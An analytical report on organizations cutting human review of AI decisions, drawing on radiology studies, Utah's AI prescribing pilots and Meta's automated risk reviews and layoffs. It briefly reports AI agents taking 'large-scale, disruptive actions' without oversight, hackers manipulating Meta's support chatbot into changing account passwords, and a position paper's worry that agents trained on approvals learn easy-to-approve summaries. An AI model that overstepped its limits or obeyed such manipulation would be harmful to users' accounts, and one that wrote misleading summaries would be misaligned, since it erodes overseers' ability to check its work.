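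The case for removing the review layer is stronger in a study of radiologists, because the AI was clearly better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared every answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

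The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet on average, the radiologists did no better with the predictions than without them, even though their estimates moved toward the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was close to certain, but got worse when it was in the middle of the range.

The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same image. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist 75 percent sure of pneumonia, starting from even odds, and the AI gives the same probability because of the same shadow. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would justify 90 percent, but this is one piece of evidence, so the radiologist should stay near 75. Moehring explains in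 an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that counting evidence twice in this way can make people less accurate, particularly when the AI is unsure.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. This supports removing reviewers from many cases. It also suggests that the remaining reviewers may do better if they decide before seeing the system's recommendation.

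The clinical history improved diagnoses, while the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists could contribute the history because the AI didn't have it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's. Depending on that overlap and the AI's ability, AI advice can help the person, impair their judgment or be replaced by full automation. In the housing benefit claim, a caseworker who phones the claimant and hears about her new job is therefore much more valuable than one who looks at the same two income figures the program has already compared.

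The radiology result is limited evidence for removing the review layer. The experts' combined opinion is not a confirmed diagnosis, so a radiologist who disagreed with it could sometimes have been right. The researchers also estimate that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's assessment with their own correctly. However, the AI used a method published in 2019, and a better one would presumably strengthen the case for automation.

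The same group has since studied how to choose which cases to automate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. An AI gave each statement a probability *x* of being true. If its probabilities are well calibrated, so that 80 percent of statements rated at 0.8 really are true, then simply following the AI gives the right answer with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who has seen *x* gets the right answer. To maximize accuracy, the AI should decide alone whenever:

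max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

Suppose the AI is right on 95 percent of the statements it rates at 0.95, and people are right on about 90 percent of them. A human check then makes those decisions worse. But if the AI is right on only 60 percent of the statements it rates at 0.6, and people are right on about 75 percent, people should decide those.

In the experiment, people were less accurate than the AI on the statements it rated as almost certainly true or false. Moehring told Krass that participants sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. The fact-checkers' main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. When reviewers are overconfident, a well-informed leader has good reason to automate.

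With GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, the best policy automated the near-certain cases and left the uncertain ones to people. It was significantly more accurate than full automation, and showing people the AI's rating made almost no difference. The researchers then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. The best policy still sent a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. A gain that small probably isn't worth what an organization would have to pay the reviewers.

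This is about the most direct evidence there is for removing reviewers, and it suggests that leaders can also err by refusing to reconsider review as models improve. But it doesn't automatically apply to benefit claims. The participants had no special training, and the estimate for the newer model reused their results from the earlier experiment. The experiment also treats marking a false statement as true like any other error, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits can make a family lose its home. Most importantly, the policy depends on calibrated probabilities. A program that compares two income figures and prints "mismatch" gives no probability, so the agency can't pick out the uncertain cases.

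Evidence from a working hospital system is encouraging but harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the hospitals introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change.

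The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Steady mortality makes a large harm less likely, but a modest rise in wrong diagnoses might not show up in it. Radiologists still read the scans, so the study supports faster review rather than no review. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least some were making many mistakes, and an average catch rate would describe few of them well.

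An organization can measure its own reviewers' performance instead of relying on figures from hospitals. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians first made a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion, then gave a final answer. An agency that recorded all three steps and later established the right answer could count how often people corrected a wrong suggestion (*d*) and how often they rejected a right one (*f*). Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* similarly advises firms to evaluate the performance of people and AI together, not just the model's.

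The Utah renewals give a rough idea of how large *f* can be. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second looked at it. The first approved 91 percent of the AI's recommendations, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent. If the second physicians were right, the first had questioned about 6 percent of the renewals that deserved approval. At that rate, the table above shows review as too expensive. But these physicians asked for more information rather than refusing outright, so a patient would usually have lost some time, not $500. Fierce Healthcare also reports that physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds.

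### Removing review in stages

Leaders can estimate these quantities before removing a review layer by reducing review gradually and collecting evidence at each step. Utah is trying this with AI prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions, with three stages of physician review.

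ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's description of three review stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists two physicians for the first stage and a monthly sample of at least 10 percent for the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

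On any of these versions, a perfect first stage would prove less than it seems to. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be near 3 percent, and with none in 500 it could be 0.6 percent. The benefits agency in the earlier example breaks even at an error rate of 0.83 percent, so it would need about 360 cases without an error before it could safely stop reviewing every case.

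The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60 percent, the limit becomes 3/(0.6 × *n*), which is 5 percent after 100 clean cases and 1 percent after 500. This is a good argument for Utah's second physician. Two people who each notice 60 percent of errors, and don't tend to miss the same ones, would together notice 84 percent and lower the limit after 100 cases to about 3.6 percent.

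According to ABC News, Utah will let the AI advance if it has 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians disagreed with five prescriptions out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 percent. The target doesn't seem demanding, since Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases.

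For acne, review after the fact may be good enough. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments from a pre-approved list, and the system blocks or escalates minors, severe cases and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. These limits keep the harm from a typical error low. They also make later review more useful, because a physician who finds a wrong prescription a week later can usually change it before it has done much damage. An agency that reviewed evictions a week later would find the same share of errors but prevent much less of the harm.

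The monthly sample catches individual mistakes and also tracks the error rate, which an organization can no longer measure once it drops review altogether. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 of them. If an update raised the error rate to 3 percent, that month's sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. The state can also restore review quickly. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and it pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every case to physician review.

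Perhaps the most valuable feature is that the company can't advance the AI on its own authority. It can propose benchmarks, but the state has to approve them, and missing one stops the advance. Nolla's executives therefore can't cut the system's review early, however confident they are in it.

Utah's prescription renewal pilot with Doctronic shows how slowly a staged review can progress. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. By then the state's medical licensing board had called for its immediate suspension, complaining that the board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. In response, state officials set up a joint working group with the board. After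 about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Utah also changed the condition for moving to the second phase from 250 prescriptions of any kind to 250 for each group of medications. With no errors in 250 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the error rate. But if only 25 of those 250 had been for psychiatric drugs, the error rate for those drugs could still have been around 12 percent. Under the original condition, they would have moved to lighter review along with everything else.

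## How belief in accuracy becomes organizational design

Nolla needs Utah's approval before it can reduce review. In most organizations, the leaders who believe in a system can reduce review themselves. They can also do it in several small steps, none of which looks like a decision to stop checking.

### From a forecast to a smaller team

Suppose the benefits agency has 60 caseworkers, who review a million claims a year, or about 67 each per working day. The director comes to believe that the program is right 99.5 percent of the time and that 20 caseworkers would be enough. Before anyone has left, the finance office takes 40 salaries of $80,000 out of next year's budget and books a saving of $3.2 million.

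During the year, 15 caseworkers retire or resign, and the agency doesn't replace them. The other 45 now face about 89 claims a day each, and a backlog builds up. To clear it, the head of the unit stops requiring a caseworker's approval for every claim. Claims now go through unless the program flags them or a claimant asks for a review. Caseworkers then have much less to do, so another 25 posts look unnecessary and the agency cuts them. Finally, the unit is limited to "complex" claims, and its head defines "complex" so that 20 people can keep up.

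The director's belief about accuracy mattered only at the start. Every later step followed from the budget or the workload, and the head of the unit could have taken them all without an opinion of the program. If a careful test in June showed that the program was right only 98 percent of the time, the unit head would have no money to act on the result.

The steps can come in a different order. Meta changed the default route first and cut jobs about half a year later. A director who only wanted to save money could take the same steps, so the steps don't show what a leader believed.

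### Five forms of removal

The simplest way for an organization to act on its belief in an AI's accuracy is to eliminate the team that checks the AI's decisions. An agency might close its caseworkers' unit, for example, and send out a program's refusals without review. Even colleagues can miss this change, though it should be the easiest to notice because a team disappears from the organization chart. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports a Meta employee's account of repeatedly trying to contact certain teams about a problem and discovering that they no longer existed.

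Under review by exception, the oversight unit remains but sees only the cases referred to it, so the result depends heavily on what triggers a review. Meta's advertising system shows how much a threshold can matter. It blocks an ad only if it estimates the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more, according to *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. If those probabilities are right, about 900 of every 1,000 ads rated at 90 percent are fraudulent, and the system lets all 1,000 run. The fault would then lie in the threshold, not in anyone's belief about accuracy. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from false positives, but it also protects revenue. The OECD entry attributes up to 10 percent of Meta's annual revenue to scam and illegal ads.

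With sampling, caseworkers check a random share of decisions, usually after they take effect. Suppose the program gets 20,000 of the million claims wrong. A 5 percent sample would include about 1,000 of those errors, which is more than enough to estimate the error rate. The other 19,000 claimants benefit only if the agency uses what it learns to look for similar cases.

A leader can also replace the reviewer with another AI, as Meta is doing with the people who check posts on its platforms. AI did half of Meta's content review tasks by June 2026, and the company planned to reach 90 percent by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Despite the headline, the figure refers to tasks, not staff. When one AI checks another, the number of errors that get through depends heavily on whether both make the same mistakes. If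 a second system misses 10 percent of the benefits program's errors, 2,000 wrong decisions get through. If both systems learned from the same faulty records and the second misses 70 percent, 14,000 get through.

Burden shifting moves the work of proving an error from the organization to the person affected by it. The woman whose housing benefit the program refused now has to find out why the two income figures differ, get a letter from her old employer and file an appeal. Hackers took over a number of Instagram accounts in 2026, and 404 Media reported that users who had lost theirs said they had no way to reach a human about the problem. Burden shifting often accompanies the other forms, because if no employee looks for an error, only somebody else can find it.

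### Meta's risk reviews

Meta's changes to product review combined several of these forms. For years, teams of reviewers checked before launch whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report that draws on internal documents, states that people did almost all of this work and that a product team could not release an update to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. Meta could not abolish the privacy reviews, because a Federal Trade Commission order requires a risk assessment for each new or modified product that uses consumer data, as the Center for Digital Democracy (2025) notes in a letter.

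In March 2025 Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments, and the new process spread through April and May. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, listing the risk areas and the requirements the project had to meet. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements, and launch.

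People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those whose teams wanted more feedback. But manual review would no longer be the default, and product teams would decide whether to ask for it. Meta evaluates those teams partly on how quickly they launch, which gives them a reason not to ask. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

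The questionnaire can also miss risks even if everyone answers honestly. A team that hasn't realized its feature could show a teenager's location to strangers won't report the risk, and the system may have no other way to detect it. A human reviewer might miss it too, but could ask a question that wasn't on the form.

Meta said in its defense that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the system's decisions on projects no human had assessed. This design is reasonable in principle, because an organization can gain by reviewing only the cases most likely to go wrong, as the debt example showed. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, also thought automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people kept a check on the systems. In the European Union, decisions about products and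 user data would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

The documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, namely AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. This may still be consistent with the claim about low-risk decisions, since changing the color of a button in teenagers' accounts is a youth matter with very little risk. But Meta's defense then depends on how well low-risk projects are separated from the others, and product teams do much of that sorting.

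Even rare sorting mistakes could let many risky projects launch. Meta says it carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. If it automated 90 percent of 30,000 reviews, 27,000 projects would launch without a human review by default. If 1 percent of those carried a serious unrecognized risk, that would be 270 launches a year. An audit of 500 of the automated decisions, chosen at random, would include about five of these cases.

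The job cuts came in October 2025. In a memo to risk staff, Protti wrote that moving from manual reviews to an automated process had delivered "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and that Meta therefore needed fewer people in some areas. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, lists the affected groups as product risk program management, shared services, and global security and privacy. Protti didn't give a number. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a *New York Times* figure of more than 100 employees, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine says at least 100 people either lost their jobs or moved to other ones.

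The memo is unusually direct evidence of a link between belief in AI accuracy and organizational design, because Protti gives accuracy as the reason for cutting posts. But it is also a kind of public justification, and a manager announcing layoffs has an obvious reason to say that the work will be done better without the people who are leaving.

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* offers a more favorable interpretation. The published parts of the memo credit automated processes and don't mention AI. Meta grew fast and hired heavily in the early 2020s, so it may have started with disorganized manual processes and then improved them until it needed fewer people. However, in a letter about fraudulent advertising, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2025) accused Meta of having "drastically cut its safety staff", including staff for reviews that the FTC requires. Radical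 Compliance didn't know how many people worked in compliance at Meta, so it is hard to say whether the company trimmed its review layer or removed most of it.

Meta described the result publicly in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, where Protti wrote that the goal was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". According to Protti, the AI fills in documents, finds the applicable legal requirements and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a "first pass", while experts are "double checking for accuracy" and concentrating on novel and high-impact cases.

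If experts check most of the AI's first passes, people are more involved than the 2025 plan suggested. But "double checking" could also mean auditing a small sample, and Protti doesn't say what share they check. Finding problems earlier helps in either case, because an engineer who gets a warning in the first week can design the problem out, while a reviewer who sees the feature the week before launch can often only delay it.

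Meta has also built some privacy rules into its software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that operate where a program accesses data, so that a privacy requirement still holds as the data moves between systems. For a rule such as "never use this phone number for advertising", such a control could be more reliable than a reviewer, who sees only what the product team says it plans to do. Someone still has to judge which rules a product needs. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that risk assessment goes beyond technical review because it requires understanding who will use a product and whom it will affect.

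### What is known about the results at Meta

Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates. The most useful comparison would be between the share of serious risks that the automated process misses and the share that human reviewers missed. Meta's audits might supply the first figure. Until the company publishes figures like these, outsiders can't tell whether the new process is safer than the old one.

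Meta has released figures for content moderation, a different kind of review. In November 2026, employees told the *Guardian* that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to Dupré, Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more actual violations.

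Both accounts could be true. If human moderators were wrong in 10 percent of cases, 13 percent fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7 percent. That average could include much better accuracy in English and worse accuracy in Somali. The figures also come from tests, so they don't measure how many mistakes remain in actual use after the cuts to the teams that handle difficult cases.

The clearest public failure came in May 2026, when hackers found that they could take over an Instagram account by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the password. The attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and hackers got into 20,000 of them, according to Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. A Meta spokesperson said that "internal back-end checks failed" and that the AI agent was not to blame. The company also said that its automated support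 had raised the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30 percent the year before. Isaac and Tan don't connect the flaw to automated risk review, so it shouldn't be counted as a result of the 2025 changes. A review before launch should find this kind of flaw, although human reviewers also miss flaws.

Later reporting showed that Meta's leaders had been planning a much larger reorganization. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and other senior executives devised Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, in which AI would take over much of the daily work and smaller teams would supervise it. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that they explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent, in two waves. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta told Reuters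 the project was about cutting costs, redesigning teams and moving staff to priority areas. Meta therefore acknowledged cost-cutting as an aim, alongside any belief in the technology.

Meta laid off about 10 percent of its staff on May 20. The night before, Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second wave of layoffs. Reuters could not establish why. Employees were in revolt, some investors were impatient, and internal data on AI agents was disappointing. According to TechSpot's summary of the data, code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 percent in a year, but the number of new or upgraded features that reached users rose only 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent.

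Incidents rose, but only about as fast as features did, so incidents per feature stayed nearly flat and incidents per code change fell by more than half. Employees still spent 70 percent more time responding to incidents, which suggests that the typical incident took more work to resolve. An internal post in April warned that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". These figures cover the whole company, so they are weak evidence about risk review in particular.

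The reorganization probably also weakened oversight in a way that a count of risk staff would not show. By June, at least 11 units had adopted small "pods", and in a related arrangement a senior leader oversaw 30 to 50 people while pod leads ran daily work without formal management authority. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes a memo in which Meta's head of personnel called the new structure "flatter" and predicted it would be more productive. A manager who reviews a subordinate's plan and can stop it provides a layer of oversight, even if nobody calls it that, and a leader with 50 subordinates has much less time to do this than one with eight.

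### Cutting staff before the results are in

Other companies have cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. The best-known evidence is Davenport and Srinivasan's December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives worldwide, reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026). According to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39 percent had made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21 percent had made large ones. Another 29 percent were hiring fewer people. Only 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they had already implemented.

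If the answers are accurate, large cuts made in anticipation of AI were about ten times as common as those that resulted from using it. But executives may not report their motives reliably, since preparing for AI is a more flattering reason for layoffs than weak sales. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called this "AI washing".

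The survey of finance chiefs by Baslandze and colleagues, however, found little sign that AI had reduced total employment, and the answers implied a fall of less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Large companies expected to cut jobs because of AI, while smaller ones expected to add some. The two surveys are compatible if most of the cuts were tiny. If all firms were the same size and 60 percent of them cut 0.5 percent of their staff, total employment would fall by only 0.3 percent. But if the 21 percent of firms that reported large reductions each cut a tenth of their staff, those cuts alone would reduce total employment by 2.1 percent. The difference probably comes partly from the samples, since the median firm in the finance chiefs' survey had just 118 employees, and partly from executives who attributed ordinary layoffs to AI.

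Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80 percent reported workforce reductions, according to Angelo. Companies with high returns from the technology were about as likely to have cut staff as those with low or negative returns. If leaders had waited for good results before cutting, cuts should have been more common at companies with high returns. The similar rates fit the idea that firms cut ahead of the evidence, though return on investment is a poor measure of accuracy. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner researcher, described the cuts as a one-time exercise "in small amounts".

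All three surveys measure headcount without counting review posts separately. A company could lay off 200 salespeople and keep every auditor, or keep its headcount steady and move its reviewers to other work. The finance chiefs expected routine clerical jobs to shrink by more than two percentage points as a share of employment over three years. Some of those jobs involve checking other people's decisions, but the survey doesn't show how many. The surveys do suggest that many leaders cut jobs before they know how well a system works, which makes it plausible that they cut review posts this way too.

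### Why removal is hard to see

A review layer usually produces the data an organization would use to judge whether it still needs that layer. Suppose again that the benefits program gets 20,000 of a million claims wrong. Caseworkers find and correct 12,000 of these errors, and a tenth of the remaining 8,000 claimants appeal successfully. The agency records 12,800 errors, and 7,200 wrong decisions stand. If the agency then removes the caseworkers and a tenth of all 20,000 affected claimants appeal successfully, it records 2,000 errors, and 18,000 wrong decisions stand. The director sees recorded errors fall by 84 percent in the year after the change, even though the number of people living with a wrong decision has more than doubled.

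In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why organizations tend to move toward danger without anyone choosing to. He pictured work as bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid the first boundary, and staff save effort to avoid the second. Both tend to move the work toward the third. People can see the first two boundaries every week in budget reports and unpaid overtime, but they may get no warning of the third until an accident happens.

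Having several layers of protection can make this worse, because relaxing one layer has no visible effect while the others still hold. Suppose three layers each catch 60 percent of the errors that reach them, and they don't tend to miss the same ones. Of 20,000 errors, 1,280 get through. If each manager relies a little more on the other two layers and lets their own layer's catch rate slip to 40 percent, 4,320 get through, more than three times as many, even though no manager has made a dramatic cut.

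Rasmussen's explanation doesn't require anyone to be overconfident, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* pays more attention to what people believed. After the second space shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. They studied the damage, concluded that the safety margin was large enough, and approved further flights. Each safe return made the next instance of damage look more acceptable. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

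Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from what they first considered safe because nothing bad has happened. She argued that the managers had largely followed the safety rules and believed the risk was acceptable, rejecting the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. A benefits agency could do the same with error rates. Its director might plan for 0.5 percent, accept 0.8 percent after a software update because there were few complaints, and later accept 1.2 percent because it is "only slightly above last year".

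Readers of Vaughan can easily see this pattern where it doesn't exist. After the Instagram hacks, Meta paused one experiment and left all its other AI support products running, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote. That could be an early stage of normalization, but Meta had fixed the flaw, and keeping a repaired product running is often sensible. Rasmussen and Vaughan also worked backward from accidents, an approach that tends to leave out organizations that relaxed a check and never suffered for it. Those organizations may simply have learned that the check was unnecessary.

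### Why removal is hard to reverse

Leaders who notice a problem may have already spent the savings. According to TechSpot, Meta intended to use some of the money from its job cuts for large pay packages to attract top AI engineers. A company that has made such commitments must find new money to restore a review team, and the executive who asks for it has to admit that the original forecast was wrong.

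The people are also hard to replace. In *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, Gergely describes Meta teams that lost critical knowledge when key engineers moved to AI training work. Meta later let some of these engineers return to their former teams, which was possible because they still worked at the company. A caseworker who left two years ago has probably found another job, and a new caseworker needs months to learn which mismatches matter.

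Because of these costs, an organization can be right to keep a review layer but unable to justify rebuilding it. In the earlier example, full review cost about $10 per decision, made up of $5 for the caseworker's time and about $5 for the correct decisions that reviewers spoiled. Each percentage point of error rate made review worth $12 per decision, so it paid for itself at any error rate above about 0.83 percent. If recruiting and training a new team added $3 per decision in the first year, the error rate would have to exceed about 1.08 percent for rehiring to pay for itself within that year. At 1 percent, a director who still had the caseworkers should keep them, but one who had already let them go and looked only at next year's budget would leave the posts empty.

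## Why the checks that remain catch less

An agency that has cut its caseworkers from 60 to 20 may still have a review layer on its organization chart, but how well that layer protects people depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which was 60 percent in most earlier examples. That share can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, and leaders rarely notice because a missed error looks just like a correct decision in the agency's records.

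### Attention, skill and time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A caseworker who confirms a refusal despite a letter in the file that explains the mismatch makes the same mistake.

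People sometimes give AI too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray study did. A reviewer can also distrust a system and still accept its output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and note that wanting to save time or reduce workload affects how much people rely on a system.

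In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. Each recruiter reviewed 44 resumes for a software engineering job. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Dell'Acqua randomly gave them an AI that was about 75, 85 or 99 percent accurate, or no AI, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI outperformed those with the 85 percent AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended.

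A more accurate AI can lead to more wrong choices if recruiters correct a smaller share of its mistakes, as an example with invented catch rates shows. If recruiters correct half the mistakes of an AI that is wrong 25 percent of the time, 12.5 percent of the final choices are wrong. If they correct only a tenth of the mistakes of an AI that is wrong 15 percent of the time, 13.5 percent are wrong.

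Buying more accurate AI can still reduce the number of wrong decisions, even if caseworkers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the benefits program improves from a 2 percent error rate to 0.5 percent. Caseworkers caught 60 percent of the old program's errors, which left 0.8 percent of decisions wrong. The new one would leave only 0.5 percent wrong even if caseworkers caught nothing. But a smaller improvement could increase the number of wrong decisions. If the error rate fell to 1.5 percent and the catch rate fell to 20 percent, 1.2 percent of decisions would be wrong.

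Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on experience with industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle what it can't, but without the routine work they lose the practice they need. They also have to watch for rare failures, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A caseworker handling 67 claims a day would encounter an error more than once a day at a 2 percent error rate, but only about once every three days at 0.5 percent.

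Some direct evidence suggests that skills decline. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centers. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

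Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems are worse with AI agents. The position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiments. An agent may ask its user for permission as it edits files, runs programs and sends messages. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

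Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor checking could make future systems harder to check. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training an agent, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, then training may reward summaries that are easy to approve. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions.

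Rising volume can make even an alert and skilled reviewer miss errors. When the agency in the earlier example went from 60 caseworkers to 45, the average time for a claim fell from about seven minutes to a little over five. Under that pressure, the first thing a caseworker drops will probably be the phone call to the claimant. Higher volume isn't always harmful. Hospital radiologists nearly doubled their monthly scans without any change in patient mortality, but they still looked at every image, whereas a hurried caseworker may skip the call, which is the most useful step.

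### The price of a careful check

Reviewers also need a reason to make the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton argue that this reason weakens as AI improves, and call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a careful check costs a worker $2 of effort and always finds an error if there is one, and the employer pays a reward *R* only for errors found. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, the worker gains on average by checking only when:

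*p* × *R* ≥ $2, so *R* ≥ $2/*p*

The reward must be at least $40 when 5 percent of outputs are wrong, and at least $400 when 0.5 percent are.

The average payment per file is still $2, whether the employer pays $40 on one file in 20 or $400 on one file in 200, but each error caught costs more. Paying $400 would still be worthwhile if a missed error costs $2,000. But a caseworker with 67 files a day would wait about three days between rewards, and would be strongly tempted by $400 to report errors that aren't there. The agency would then need someone to check the reported errors.

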